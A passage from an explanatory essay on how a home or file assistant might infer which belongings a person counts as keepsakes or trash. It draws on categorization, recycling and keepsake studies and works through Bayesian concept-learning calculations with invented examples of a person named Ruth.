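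For things to put in a car, 9% of the students were in a group with no identifiable criterion in common, and for wedding gifts the largest group was of this kind. So an assistant that matches each new user to one of a few known types will probably meet some people who fit none of them.

### What age predicts, and what people expect of each other

An assistant could guess a user's criterion or threshold more easily if these varied predictably with something it already knew, such as age. *Age-Related Degree and Criteria Differences in Semantic Categorization* (Verheyen, Droeshout and Storms, 2019) tested for age differences in both, using the same eight everyday categories and 1,868 adults in Flanders. It compared people aged 62 and over with younger adults, in separate analyses of men, women, and a subset of the women matched for education. The older group's estimated threshold was lower in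 19 of the 24 comparisons, but many of the differences were too uncertain to rely on, and only those for fish and vegetables were reliable in all three analyses.

Even the reliable differences were small. Older men's average threshold for vegetables was 0.42 lower than younger men's, which would raise the chance of their calling a borderline plant a vegetable from 50% to about 60%. On average, the two age groups placed about three of the 24 things in a category differently. Among the matched women, for example, older participants were more inclined to count scorpions and spiders as insects, while younger ones were more inclined to count worms and maggots. But the overall orders correlated above .99, so knowing a person's age would help very little in predicting their criterion for any of these words. Keepsakes might differ more between generations, since people acquire them over a lifetime,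 but the study did not include them.

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, used a more sensitive test for hidden groups and found many more of them. They recruited 1,799 people online and asked each about one animal or politician, with questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. They grouped people by their answers, allowing for inconsistent answers from the same person. The chance that two random people fell into the same group, and so shared a concept, ranged from about 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a seal is graceful, and the numbers of groups were similar.

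These percentages don't measure how often people misunderstand each other, since two people can differ over whether seals are graceful and still point to the same seals. Marti and colleagues also report that people agreed with their own repeated answers 88% of the time but with each other's only 50% of the time, which they describe as an even chance of agreeing. The 50% figure is hard to interpret because the reported agreement for some individual words is as low as 33%. If a share p of people choose the first of two answers, two people picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half.

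The most useful finding for an assistant is that people misjudge how many others agree with them. For each answer, participants guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. They tended to guess about two thirds, whether the true figure was 80% or close to zero. If Ruth assumes that most people share her idea of a "keepsake", she will tell an assistant to set the keepsakes aside without thinking to explain which things she means.

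### One person, two criteria

All these models give a person one criterion per category. Researchers had generally assumed that when people contradict themselves, their threshold has moved but their criterion has stayed the same. In the paper with the chess and hiking example, Verheyen and colleagues tested that assumption by having 60 first-year students judge 132 things twice, about a month apart. Three categories were named by ordinary nouns (fish, sports and tools), and three were ad hoc (things to rescue from a burning house, transport between Brussels and London, and weapons for hunting).

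When asked a second time, the students changed 16% of their answers for the ordinary categories and 19% for the ad hoc ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only eight of the 132 things got the same answer from every student both times. Seven were clear cases from ordinary categories, such as goldfish, tennis and hammers, and the eighth was people, from the ad hoc category of things to rescue from a fire.

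To find out whether students' criteria had changed, the researchers entered each student's two sessions into the mixture model as if they came from different people, then checked whether both landed in the same group.

| | Students who changed any answer | Of these, changed group |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 53 | 9 (17%) |
| Sports | 59 | 14 (24%) |
| Tools | 60 | 17 (28%) |
| Burning house | 54 | 11 (20%) |
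| Brussels to London | 59 | 7 (12%) |
| Hunting weapons | 59 | 9 (15%) |

Of the inconsistent cases, 16% in the ad hoc categories involved a change of group, against 23% in the ordinary ones, and this difference was not significant either. Nearly three quarters of the students changed group for at least one of the six categories. So people sometimes switch criteria, but they don't seem to switch more often for categories that serve a purpose. Verheyen and colleagues suggest that these particular ad hoc categories may already have been well established in the students' memories, and that people hold competing goals, such as comfort and speed, whose prominence varies between occasions.

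The percentages count people, so they don't show how many of the changed answers came from a new criterion. They are also probably too high for categories in general, as the researchers acknowledge, because the study used categories that had already split other students into two groups. Some of the switches may be chance, since the model had only 20 or 24 answers from each session, although most of the students who switched had a high probability of belonging to a different group each time. Read cautiously, the results suggest that at least four in five of the inconsistent cases came from chance or a moved threshold rather than a new criterion. But the task gave these students no reason to think differently the second time. Ruth has a reason whenever she turns from packing to her tax return, so an assistant in her home should expect changes of criterion to be more common.

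### Telling noise from a change of criterion

When Ruth contradicts an earlier choice, the cause could be chance, a moved threshold or a new criterion, and each would produce a different pattern. Chance mostly affects decisions about things near the boundary, in either direction. A moved threshold shifts decisions in one direction, so she keeps either more than before or less. For example, she would be over 40 times more likely to reject the stub and the mug but keep the drawing with a threshold of 8 than with a threshold of 5. A new criterion can reverse her decisions about things far from the old boundary, and in both directions at once.

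Suppose the assistant has been using the criterion of personal value with a threshold of 5, and allows a 5% chance that Ruth has started on her tax return and so changed her criterion. If she has, there is a 90% chance that she will reject the stub, and also a 90% chance that she will reject the drawing and keep the bill. If she rejects the stub, the probability of a change rises only to about 15%, because she would do that 27% of the time under the old criterion. If she instead rejects the drawing and keeps the bill, the probability rises above 99%, because the chance of both under the old criterion is about 1 in 8,000.

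An assistant that took the rejected stub as proof of a new criterion would discard what it had learned every time Ruth wavered. If it dismissed the rejected drawing as noise instead, it would average her two sessions and conclude that she keeps both drawings and paid bills about half the time, which isn't true of either session. Watching her decide about more ticket stubs won't help much to prevent either error, because she is unsure about them under the old criterion. The assistant can learn more from the things she would keep under one criterion and throw away under the other, which in her box are the drawing, the mug and the bill.

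## How people decide what to keep and what to throw away

Most of the evidence so far comes from students answering questions about words. People may behave differently when they are holding a real object near a bin, and a few researchers have studied whether they do.

### A sheet of paper in pieces

Trudel and Argo (2013), in *The Effect of Product Size and Form Distortion on Consumer Recycling Behavior*, found in a field study and four laboratory studies that people don't always treat cut-up paper as recyclable, even though it is just as recyclable as a whole sheet. In one experiment, described in Smithsonian magazine's *Just Denting an Aluminum Can Makes People Less Likely to Recycle It*, the researchers gave 150 undergraduates a sheet of paper and a pair of scissors, and asked some of them to cut the paper up, supposedly to evaluate the scissors. On the way out, everyone had to put their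 paper in either a recycling bin or the garbage can beside it. More than 80% of the students with a whole sheet recycled it, compared with 44% of those with pieces. Dented aluminium cans were also more likely to end up in the trash than undented ones.

Trudel explained the result in an interview with Boston University by saying that things seem less useful once they lose their usual form, and that people put useless things in the trash. If so, the criterion for "trash" is a lack of usefulness, at least for paper and cans, and damage is a sign of it that a camera can detect.

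The effect of size and crumpling may not be general. Campbell (2016) gave 60 people a smooth full sheet, a crumpled full sheet, a half sheet and an eighth of a sheet, one at a time. They thought they were in a memory study and had to dispose of one piece after each sorting task. Neither size nor crumpling made any difference, and 90% of participants recycled all four pieces. At Trudel and Argo's 44% recycling rate for small pieces, at most 44% could have done so. Campbell, Hankla and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Product Characteristics on Recycling Behavior*, put the share who recycled everything at 93% and suggest that people may have reacted to being in a study, or that awareness of recycling had grown. Campbell's thesis also mentions that each participant handled all four pieces. Someone who has just recycled a whole sheet can easily see that an eighth of a sheet is the same material.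 If that explains the result, what Ruth does with an object could depend on what an assistant showed her just before it.

These experiments also don't test the decision that matters most in Ruth's flat, which is whether to keep something or get rid of it. The students were getting rid of the paper either way and chose only which bin to put it in.

*Trash or Recycle?* reports four further studies and treats throwing cut, torn or crumpled paper in the trash as an error of categorization. Signs showing paper in these forms made the error less common. An assistant that learns by watching can pick up a person's mistakes. If Ruth puts crumpled paper in the trash all week, an assistant that does the same has predicted her behaviour correctly, even though a sign above the bin might have changed what she did. Local rules can settle whether she was wrong about recycling, but nobody publishes rules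 for keepsakes, so it is much harder to say that she has made a mistake with those.

A personal link to an object can affect how people dispose of it, even when the object is worth nothing. In seven studies reported in *The Recycled Self*, Trudel, Argo and Meng (2016) found that people were less likely to put everyday products such as cups and cans in the trash if the products were linked to their identity. According to Trudel, people are far more likely to recycle something if it has their correctly spelled name on it.

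### Things that lose their value and regain it

Age is an imperfect guide to what is trash, because most objects become less useful as they age but some later gain value. In *Rubbish Theory*, first published in 1979, the anthropologist Michael Thompson describes two categories that society imposes on objects. Transient objects lose value and have a limited life, while durable ones keep their value or gain more. A transient object that has lost all its value may survive as rubbish, which nobody thinks about, until an imaginative person sees it differently and it becomes durable. Thompson gives antiques, vintage cars and period homes as examples. According to Walford's *Rubbish*, Thompson's book opens with Stevengraphs, machine-woven silk bookmarks from the Victorian period that collectors now seek.

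These things made the whole journey, which most rubbish never does. The theory is also about what a society values, rather than one household. But Kirk and Sellen (2008), in *On Human Remains*, found a similar case in a family home. A semi-retired engineer had kept the last circuit board of their working life in a drawer for 20 years and had only recently framed it. For nearly all that time, anyone tidying the drawer would have seen an obsolete electronic part. Under a rule that treats older things as more disposable, the case for throwing it out would have grown stronger every year until it was framed.

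### Why families keep things

Clinicians who study hoarding sort people's reasons for saving things into sentimental, instrumental and intrinsic ones. Ruth keeps the mug for a sentimental reason. At tax time she keeps the bill for an instrumental reason, because she will need it. Someone who saves a glass bottle because it is beautiful has an intrinsic reason. People who hoard seem to give much the same reasons as everyone else but apply them to far more things, which suggests a lower threshold for saving things rather than unusual criteria.

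Kirk and Sellen studied the sentimental reasons for keeping things. They visited 11 families, with members aged from 5 to 70, and asked for a tour of everything in the home that had sentimental value. They photographed what they saw, then came back a week or two later with some of the photographs and asked why each family had kept those things.

People kept things to maintain a sense of who they were, to stay connected with a shared past, to leave a legacy, or to honour someone or something. One father kept parts of the engine from his first motorbike. Another family had a rule never to leave a beach on holiday without a heart-shaped stone. A mother stored the toys that her adopted children had brought from their previous families, because she thought the children might one day want to understand where they had come from. Her own feelings about the toys would have been a poor guide to whether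 to keep them, because she was keeping them for her children.

One woman still cooked with her grandmother's ladle, which reminded her of their time together in the kitchen. She had both an instrumental and a sentimental reason to keep it. An assistant that knew only that she cooked with it might reasonably offer to replace it with a better one.

Some families also kept things they didn't much want, usually out of sight, such as upsetting letters and old schoolwork that had taken too much work to be thrown away. In their 2010 article of the same name, Kirk and Sellen add that people sometimes keep an object so that they can "safely forget". An assistant that threw out everything Ruth said she didn't like would lose all of these.

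Eleven families are too few to show how common each reason is. The families also chose which objects to show, and the study left out things they kept for purely practical reasons. More importantly, Kirk and Sellen saw only what the families had kept. They would have needed to see what the same family had thrown away to know what distinguished the engine parts from other old metal.

### Keeping the memory but not the object

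Owen photographed his child's drawing and no longer needs the paper. In *Can Encouraging Picture-Taking Increase Donations of Used Goods?* (2018), Karen Winterich, Rebecca Reczek and Julie Irwin tested whether suggesting that people photograph their things makes them readier to part with them. When people in the early studies chose a way to preserve the memory of an object, 62% chose to photograph it, 13% chose to write a note, and 22% preferred something else, such as a scrapbook page.

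They then ran two donation drives in residence halls at Pennsylvania State University. Some signs suggested photographing sentimental things before donating them, and others simply asked for donations. In the first drive, held in mixed halls with over 800 students, the photograph message brought in 35% more items. The second took place in six halls that housed 797 women. According to MinnPost's *Taking photos of your stuff might just help you declutter your house* (2017), 613 items came from the three halls with the photograph message and 533 from the other three, a difference of 15%.

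Those counts cover everything the students gave, sentimental or not. Chance would rarely produce a gap of 80 items if each item were a separate decision, but people give things away by the bagful, so a few students having a big clear-out in one hall could account for much of the gap. The students also did not have to take a photograph. Winterich and colleagues suspect that just thinking about taking one can help, because it makes people realise they are holding on to the memory rather than the thing.

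In a separate study at a thrift store, donors who received a picture of their sentimental item felt less as though they had lost a piece of themselves than donors who didn't. The journal article *Keeping the memory but not the possession* (2017) proposes that this is why photographs increase donations, and tests the idea in five laboratory experiments. MinnPost notes that most of the laboratory work involved hypothetical donations, so participants didn't have to give anything up.

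Photographs did not make people more willing to sell sentimental things, apparently because people dislike putting a price on them. So Ruth might put an old dress among the things to give away but not among the things to sell, and an instruction to "get rid of what I don't need" would be ambiguous until she said whether she was giving things away or selling them. In *Scientists find clever way to help you de-clutter your home* (2017), Reczek also doubts that a photograph would be enough for something like a wedding dress.

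The families Kirk and Sellen studied drew similar distinctions. Many thought a digital copy of something on paper could be almost as good as the original, but some said nothing could replace a physical object. With old tapes, they cared about the recordings and not at all about the cassettes. An assistant therefore can't assume that a scan will satisfy Ruth because a photograph satisfied Owen, even if both call the drawing a keepsake.

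### Papers and files

People also keep many things for reasons that are hard to call sentimental. When the staff of an industrial research laboratory had to move offices around 2000, they kept large paper archives and valued them highly, even though their jobs and interests had changed and much of their information had become available online. Only 49% of the contents were unique documents. The rest were copies of publicly available material and things they hadn't read.

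People who filed their papers accumulated more of them and looked at them less often than people who left theirs in piles. One explanation is that they filed papers to clear their desks before they knew whether the papers would matter, and then didn't want to waste that work by throwing the papers away. In this office, a neatly labelled folder was partly a sign that its owner liked a clear desk, so an assistant could be wrong to infer that the owner valued what was inside. These were research workers with unusually large amounts to read, so the differences may not be the same elsewhere.

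Digital storage removes most of the pressure to choose what to keep. Vitale, Janzen and McGrenere studied how people preserve their data and described tendencies towards hoarding and minimalism. In *CHI 2018 rebuttal*, their reply to reviewers, they agreed to present the two as parts of a spectrum. An assistant that treats them this way is less likely to label its user a minimalist after brief observation and start deleting things. Even an accurate position on the spectrum would show only how much a person keeps, not which things. Keeping a lot can also be deliberate, and *Everyone has their reasons for curating the data*, a 2025 article, analyses data hoarding as a form of curation.

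### What an assistant can and can't see

An assistant with a camera or disk access can observe quite a few cues, but all have exceptions that matter for keepsakes.

| Cue | What it usually suggests | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Use | People keep what they use | Some keepsakes stay in a box all year |
| Damage | Broken things are trash | A toy may be worn out because a child loved it |
| Duplication | The spare can go | A backup is a copy made on purpose |
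| Origin | Inherited and handmade things are keepsakes | The owner may have inherited a whole houseful |
| Link to a person | A name or handwriting makes a thing worth keeping | Ruth's electricity bill has her name on it |
| Place | Things on display matter most | The circuit board spent 20 years in a drawer |

Whether someone keeps an object often depends on things the assistant can't see. Looking at a stone doesn't reveal which holiday it came from, whom the owner is keeping it for, whether a photograph would do instead, or whether the owner feels obliged to keep it. When Ruth's grandparent died, an ordinary mug became a keepsake, although the mug itself hadn't changed. An object can also stop being a keepsake. Hoven, Orth and Zijlema note in *Possessions and Memories* that the connection between a possession and a memory can loosen or disappear, sometimes only for a while.

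Programs that clear out files usually have age, last access and file type to work with. Age has the problem that Thompson's bookmarks illustrate. Last access is good for finding files in current use but much worse for telling keepsakes from trash. Kirk and Sellen's participants looked through their most hidden things perhaps once a year. Suppose Ruth opens an old photograph at random moments, once a year on average. The chance that she hasn't opened it in the past 90 days is e^(−90/365), or about 78%. For a file she will never want again, the chance is 100%. If the assistant initially considered a file equally likely to be a keepsake or trash, 90 days without access would lower the probability that it is a keepsake only from 50% to 44%, and a year would lower it to 27%. By contrast, a spreadsheet that she opens about once a week has about a 3 in a million chance of going 90 days unopened.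 Some things, such as a scanned birth certificate, are worth keeping for practical reasons even if nobody looks at them for a decade.

File type doesn't help much either. Kirk and Sellen found that families kept emails as well as photographs and videos. They also kept work documents that they no longer needed but that gave them a feeling of achievement. A typical phone holds plenty of photographs that nobody will want again, such as those of parking signs and Wi-Fi passwords. Owen's phone also has the picture of his child's drawing, which is the only copy if he has thrown away the original. A program that recognises photographs of paper may confuse it with an old receipt.

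## Inferring the boundary from a few examples

Suppose Ruth puts the ticket stub and the child's drawing in her moving box, then stops to answer the phone. The assistant has seen two examples of "keep" and must predict whether she would keep the other four things. Bayesian concept learning is a way to work out how much so few examples show. It gives a probability to each of several rules Ruth might be following and uses all of them to make the prediction. In an early paper on the method, *A Bayesian Framework for Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum suggested that it might lead to programs that learn from a user's examples.

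### Three rules and two examples

The method starts with candidate extensions, the sets of things that "keep" might cover. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the assistant considers only three rules. Ruth might be keeping mementos (the stub, the drawing and the mug), paper (the stub, the drawing and the bill), or anything that isn't dead (everything except the battery).

Each rule h has a prior, P(h), which is its probability before the assistant sees any examples. Here each prior is 1/3. The likelihood, P(D | h), is the probability of seeing these particular examples if h is the right rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

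P(h | D) = P(D | h) P(h) / Σ P(D | h′) P(h′)

The sum runs over all the rules, and the result is the posterior.

All three rules include the stub and the drawing, so checking for consistency can't separate them. But suppose Ruth picks her examples at random from the things that belong in the category. If the category contains |h| things, each has a 1/|h| chance of being the one she picks, and a particular series of n picks has the probability

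P(D | h) = (1 / |h|)ⁿ

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, call this the size principle. It comes from earlier work by Tenenbaum, including a 2001 article with Thomas Griffiths. When the examples fit both a small set and a large one, they favor the small set by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of examples. If Ruth were keeping anything that isn't dead, she could just as easily have picked the cable, so it would be a bit of a coincidence that both her picks were paper mementos.

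| Rule | Things included | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mementos | 3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | .424 |
| Paper | 3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | .424 |
| Anything not dead | 5 | 1/3 | 1/25 | .153 |

To predict what Ruth will do with a thing, the assistant adds up the posteriors of all the rules that include it:

P(x ∈ E | D) = Σ P(h | D), for every rule h that includes x

The mug is a memento, the bill is paper, and neither is dead, so each gets .576 (summed before rounding). The cable gets .153 and the battery 0. Strictly, the likelihood should rule out Ruth picking the same thing twice, but this correction changes the posteriors only to .435, .435 and .130.

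Adding over all the rules is called hypothesis averaging. An assistant that used only the single best rule would have to guess between the two tied rules, mementos and paper. It would then keep the mug and throw away the bill, or the reverse, and its predictions would not show that it had guessed.

The .576 reflects the assistant's uncertainty about Ruth's rule, which is different from her own wavering over the stub. One more example could remove much of the assistant's uncertainty. If she packs the mug next, that rules out the paper hypothesis, the posterior for mementos rises to .822, and the bill's probability falls to .178.

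### Why the assistant needs a prior

An assistant that started with no assumptions, giving all 64 possible "keep" sets the same prior, would have no reason to treat the mug differently from the battery. Sixteen of the sets contain both the stub and the drawing. The most probable of these contains nothing else, and the mug, the bill, the cable and the battery each have a .355 probability of being in the "keep" set. Xu and Tenenbaum say more generally that a learner can go beyond the examples only if the prior concentrates on a small share of the possible sets. An assistant can get such a prior from other users or from text, as "Starting from other people's categories" discusses.

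The candidates can also be different thresholds on one criterion. In the invented ratings of personal value from earlier, any threshold low enough to include the stub also includes the drawing and the mug. The bill and the cable share fourth place, so Ruth keeps either the top three things, the top five or all six. With equal priors, the size principle gives these options probabilities of .621, .224 and .155, so the bill has a .379 chance of being something she keeps. An assistant can therefore learn something about where her threshold lies without seeing her reject anything.

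### What counts as a fep

Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people narrow their guesses in this way. They asked 22 students to help a puppet who spoke another language. The students saw one or three photographs of things with a made-up name, such as "fep", and picked out the other feps from 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles.

After one example, such as a Dalmatian, students picked 96% of the things of the same narrow kind (other Dalmatians), 76% of those that shared only its everyday category (other dogs) and 9% of those that shared only its broad category (other animals). After three Dalmatians, they picked only 16% of the other dogs, although nothing they had seen ruled out "dog" as the meaning. After three different dogs, they picked 91% of the other dogs but only 4% of the other animals.

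Three- and four-year-olds did something similar, though less consistently. In one experiment with 36 children, the experimenter named either one object three times or three similar objects once each. The children extended the word to 40% of the things in the same everyday category after seeing one object named, but to only 6% after seeing three. They heard the word three times in both cases, so the difference came from the number of objects. By the same reasoning, an assistant that sees Ruth pick up the same stub three times has only one example.

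The Bayesian model's predictions correlated at .89 with the adults' choices. When Xu and Tenenbaum added a preference for everyday categories such as "dog" and adjusted its strength to fit the data, the correlation rose to .99. Versions without the size principle didn't narrow enough after three examples, and versions without hypothesis averaging were too all-or-nothing after one. But Xu and Tenenbaum derived the candidate sets from the same adults' ratings of how similar the objects were, and had asked them to base those ratings on whatever had mattered to them in the word task. An assistant has no such ratings from a new user, so it shouldn't expect to predict that well.

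These were also taxonomic categories, which fit inside one another as Dalmatians fit inside dogs. The mathematics still works when categories only partly overlap. Xu and Tenenbaum discuss a shopper in a furniture store who hears a new word that might mean "table" or "wood". "Mementos" and "paper" overlap in the same way in Ruth's box.

The narrowing effect is real but depends on the order of the trials. In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) report 12 online experiments with 50 participants each. The effect was large, at over one standard deviation, when people saw the single examples first, but it disappeared or slightly reversed when they saw the sets of three first. Lewis and Frank think this is because people still had the three earlier examples in mind when they saw the single one.

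### Whether Ruth chose the examples

The size principle assumes that the examples were drawn only from the category's members, which psychologists call strong sampling. This assumption is reasonable if Ruth hands over the stub and the drawing and says "keep things like these". She could have handed over the cable, so its absence is evidence against the widest rule.

Suppose instead that the stub and the drawing were on top of the pile, and she kept each as she came to it. She hasn't reached the cable yet, so its absence from the moving box isn't evidence of whether she would keep it. This is weak sampling, in which things come up regardless of whether they belong. The likelihood is the same for every rule that includes both examples, so each of the three rules still has a probability of one third. The mug and the bill each have a .667 probability of belonging, and the cable has a .333 probability,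 more than twice what it had under strong sampling.

Much of what an assistant knows about its user comes from logs of ordinary behaviour, which are often closer to weak sampling. Which files Ruth opens and saves depends on search results, the order of a folder and her work that week. If the assistant applies the size principle anyway, it becomes more confident as the log grows, whether or not it is right. Each example multiplies the odds of a rule that covers three things over one that covers five by 5/3. If the same ratio held across a whole disk, 20 examples would multiply the odds by more than 27,000, even if they were the first 20 files in one folder. But if Ruth has gone through all her photographs and filled an album called "keepsakes", strong sampling is a fair approximation, even though the assistant never asked her for examples.

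Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, allow for cases in between. In their model, each observation has a probability θ of being strongly sampled, so that for a thing x that belongs in h

P(x | h, θ) = (1 − θ) / N + θ / |h|

where N is the number of things that could have come up, which is six for Ruth's box.

| | θ = 1 (strong) | θ = ½ | θ = 0 (weak) |
|---|---|---|---|
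| Chipped mug | .576 | .606 | .667 |
| Paid bill | .576 | .606 | .667 |
| Phone cable | .153 | .212 | .333 |
| Dead battery | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A low θ also suits observations that largely repeat one another. In an example from Navarro and colleagues, someone who learns about beer by drinking several similar Australian lagers should not conclude much about Belgian ale. Likewise, the fifty photographs Ruth saved from one wedding reflect something closer to one decision than to fifty.

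In their experiments, most people generalised as if they assumed some mixture of strong and weak sampling, but the mixture differed greatly between people. Xu and Tenenbaum had compared examples chosen by a knowledgeable teacher with the same kind of examples chosen by the learner, and found that people generalised more narrowly from the teacher's. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated that comparison five times. All five results were in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. Pooling these results with the original data gives an effect of 0.53 standard deviations, about a third of the 1.49 first reported for adults. These experiments tested how people learn from examples, but θ should depend on how carefully Ruth would choose examples for an assistant, which they didn't measure.

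### Rules built from simpler rules

People's criteria for keeping things are often combinations, such as "reminds me of somebody and fits in a drawer, or I need it for my taxes". Nobody could list all of these in advance. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) generates them with a grammar, which builds complex rules by joining simple features with "and", "or" and "not". The grammar also gives each rule a prior probability, which falls roughly exponentially with the rule's length because every extra symbol lowers it.

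Without that penalty, the size principle would favour rules that fit the examples too closely. Suppose the assistant adds "paper but not a bill" to its three rules. This rule covers just the stub and the drawing, so its likelihood is 1/4. With the same prior as the others, its posterior would be .488, the highest of the four. If its extra length cuts its prior to a quarter of theirs, its posterior falls to .192, and mementos and paper are again the most probable, at .342 each.

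Goodman and colleagues use a likelihood that, unlike the size principle, falls exponentially with the number of examples a rule gets wrong, because any example might be an outlier. If Ruth drops the battery in the moving box by mistake, the assistant doesn't have to abandon every rule that excludes batteries. The model fit people's judgments well in several well-known category-learning experiments, including the judgments of individual participants.

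Uncertainty about which rule is right helps to explain how strict rules can produce gradual judgments. Each rule either includes a thing or excludes it, but an unsure learner is more confident that the thing belongs if more of the plausible rules include it. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026), a survey of models that represent concepts as programs, also describes a method that searches for the shortest rule. An assistant that used only that rule would lose this gradation, so it couldn't warn the person that an item, such as a bill, was a close call.

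### When the goal is uncertain too

So far the assistant has assumed that it knows what Ruth is doing. If it doesn't, it can treat her goal as another unknown and average over goals as well as rules. With the word w, the person u, the context c and the evidence D as before, the probability that x belongs is

P(x ∈ E | w, u, c, D) = Σ_g Σ_h [x ∈ h] P(h | g, w, u, D) P(g | w, u, c, D)

where [x ∈ h] is 1 if rule h includes x and 0 if it doesn't. The outer sum runs over possible goals, such as moving and doing taxes, and the inner sum over the rules she might follow for each goal. A goal works by changing the prior on the rules:

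P(h | g, w, u, D) ∝ P(D | h) P(h | g, w, u)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", since the results still need rescaling to add up to 1.

Suppose Ruth has "tax return" on her calendar, and the assistant expects people doing their taxes to want paper. It assigns priors of .1 to mementos, .8 to paper and .1 to anything not dead. After the stub and the drawing, the posteriors are .107, .855 and .038. The bill's probability rises from .576 to .893, and the mug's falls to .145. If the calendar is blank and the assistant considers moving and taxes equally likely, the probabilities are .748 for the bill and .342 for the mug.

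Examples can also reveal the goal, because the same examples are more probable under some goals than others. Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2008) built a model of word learning on a similar idea. The model simultaneously infers what speakers are trying to communicate and what their words mean, and it learned a vocabulary from recorded interactions between mothers and children.

In this case, though, the assistant has misunderstood what people do at tax time. Only the bill meets Ruth's criterion then, and the rule "paper" is a crude substitute for that criterion. Suppose the assistant adds the right rule, giving it a prior of .9 if she is doing her taxes and 0 if she is moving, and divides the rest equally among the three old rules. The new rule excludes both the stub and the drawing, so seeing her keep them makes it much less likely that she is doing her taxes. If that probability was 50%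 beforehand, it falls to about 9%, and the bill's probability returns to .576. With the "paper" rule, the same two examples had made it slightly more likely that she was doing her taxes.

### Missing rules, pauses and effort

The posteriors add up to 1 even if every rule on the list is wrong. Ruth may be keeping whatever her child might want one day, and the assistant will still divide its confidence among mementos, paper and anything not dead. One remedy is to add a catch-all rule that covers all six things. If its prior is .1, its probability falls to .034 after the stub and the drawing. If Ruth then deliberately packs the battery, that probability rises to 1 because no other rule allows the battery. The assistant should then look for new rules. The more readily an assistant tolerates outliers, the longer it will take to notice that its list is wrong, because it can dismiss the battery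 as a slip.

The assistant also shouldn't treat silence as a label. When Ruth went to answer the phone, the mug, the bill, the cable and the battery were still on the table. If the assistant took that to mean she had rejected them, it would have to discard all three rules, even if one of them was right, because each includes at least one of those items. By contrast, if Ruth actually said she didn't want the bill, only the mementos rule would remain, because Xu and Tenenbaum give a likelihood of zero to any hypothesis that includes a known non-member.

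Even after Ruth finishes packing, what she has left behind depends partly on effort. Suppose she has a 90% chance of packing any flat thing or cable she wants to keep, but only a 30% chance of packing the mug, because it needs wrapping and she is tired. She finishes with only the stub and the drawing in the moving box. If her rule was mementos, the probability of this result is .9 × .9 × .7, or .567. If it was paper, the probability is .9 × .9 × .1, or .081, because she would have left out a bill that is easy to pack. Starting from equal priors, the assistant should put the chance that she wants the mug at about 88%. If it ignored effort and used 90% for everything, it would put the chance at only about 50%. These packing rates are invented, and an assistant would have to estimate the real ones, but in general, leaving something behind is weaker evidence that a person doesn't want it when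 packing it takes more work.

### Neural networks and language models

A neural network can learn to make such inferences with or without starting from a hand-written list of rules. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) starts from such a list, in a Bayesian model of the number game. In this game, people see a few numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and judge which others fit the same concept. The study rewrites the Bayesian model as a neural network with the same starting values, then trains the network further on people's answers. It also traces individual predictions to the hypotheses that influenced them most. Doing the same for an assistant would make it easier to find out why it classified the mug as trash.

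Language models can infer a rule from examples in a prompt, but they may not weigh the possible rules as people do. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave 255 sets of numbers to OpenAI's o1-mini and compared its answers with people's and with a Bayesian model's. People readily generalised from one number, but o1-mini mostly accepted only the number it had seen. With four examples, it matched the Bayesian model about as well as people did. Its answers most resembled those of a version of the Bayesian model with no prior, which favours the smallest set that fits the examples. An assistant that generalised this way, shown only the ticket stub, would infer that Ruth wanted to keep that stub but nothing about similar items.

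Newer models have overtaken o1-mini, so this may no longer describe a current assistant. The human results matter more here. Bazigaran and Sohn measured how far each version of the Bayesian model was from people's answers, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The standard version scored 0.36. Removing the size principle gave 0.33, while using only the most probable hypothesis gave 0.60. So in this task averaging over hypotheses mattered a great deal, but the size principle hardly mattered, unlike in Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments.

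Alternatively, a language model can write the list of rules, which is the hardest part to write by hand. It can suggest a rule such as "things her child might want one day" and judge which objects fit it, while a separate calculation gives the posteriors. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) belongs to a line of research that combines probabilities with rules written as sentences or programs. Because the calculation is separate, a developer can set θ close to 1 for examples that Ruth chose to show the assistant and much lower for examples it found in a log.

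## Starting from other people's categories

In the last section, the assistant gave its three rules equal priors, which kept the arithmetic simple but had no basis in how people pack. Ruth has shown the assistant only two things, so a better prior has to come from other people. It can come from records of what other users kept, or from a language model trained on what people have written about their belongings.

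### Pooling records from other users

Suppose the assistant has records of 100 people who packed for a move. Of these, 58 kept mementos, 10 kept paper and 30 kept anything that wasn't dead. The other two packed like Owen, keeping only what they would use or claim as an expense, which in a box like this means the stub and the cable. If the assistant uses these shares as its priors, then after Ruth packs the stub and the drawing, the probability that she keeps the mug is .873 and the probability that she keeps the bill is .264. With equal priors, both would be .576.

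Owen does worse, because pooling helps people whose criteria are common and at first hurts everyone else. Once he has packed his stub and his cable, only two rules still fit: his own and "anything not dead". Since the records contain so few people like him, the assistant gives his child's drawing a .706 probability of belonging in the box. With equal priors on all four rules, the probability would have been .138.

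A hierarchical Bayesian model treats each person as a draw from a population, so it can learn a prior from everyone's categories and each person's habits at the same time. It can also learn from other people how much to infer from one example given by a new user. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning Overhypotheses with Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, explain this with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone who has opened several bags of marbles, and found that the marbles in each bag were all the same colour, can guess the colour of all the marbles in a new bag after seeing one.

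Ticket stubs can work like marbles. Suppose people keep half of all their stubs on average, and let two numbers a and b describe how the habit varies across the population. (Technically, these are the parameters of a beta distribution.) If a new user has kept k out of n stubs, the chance that they will keep the next one is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

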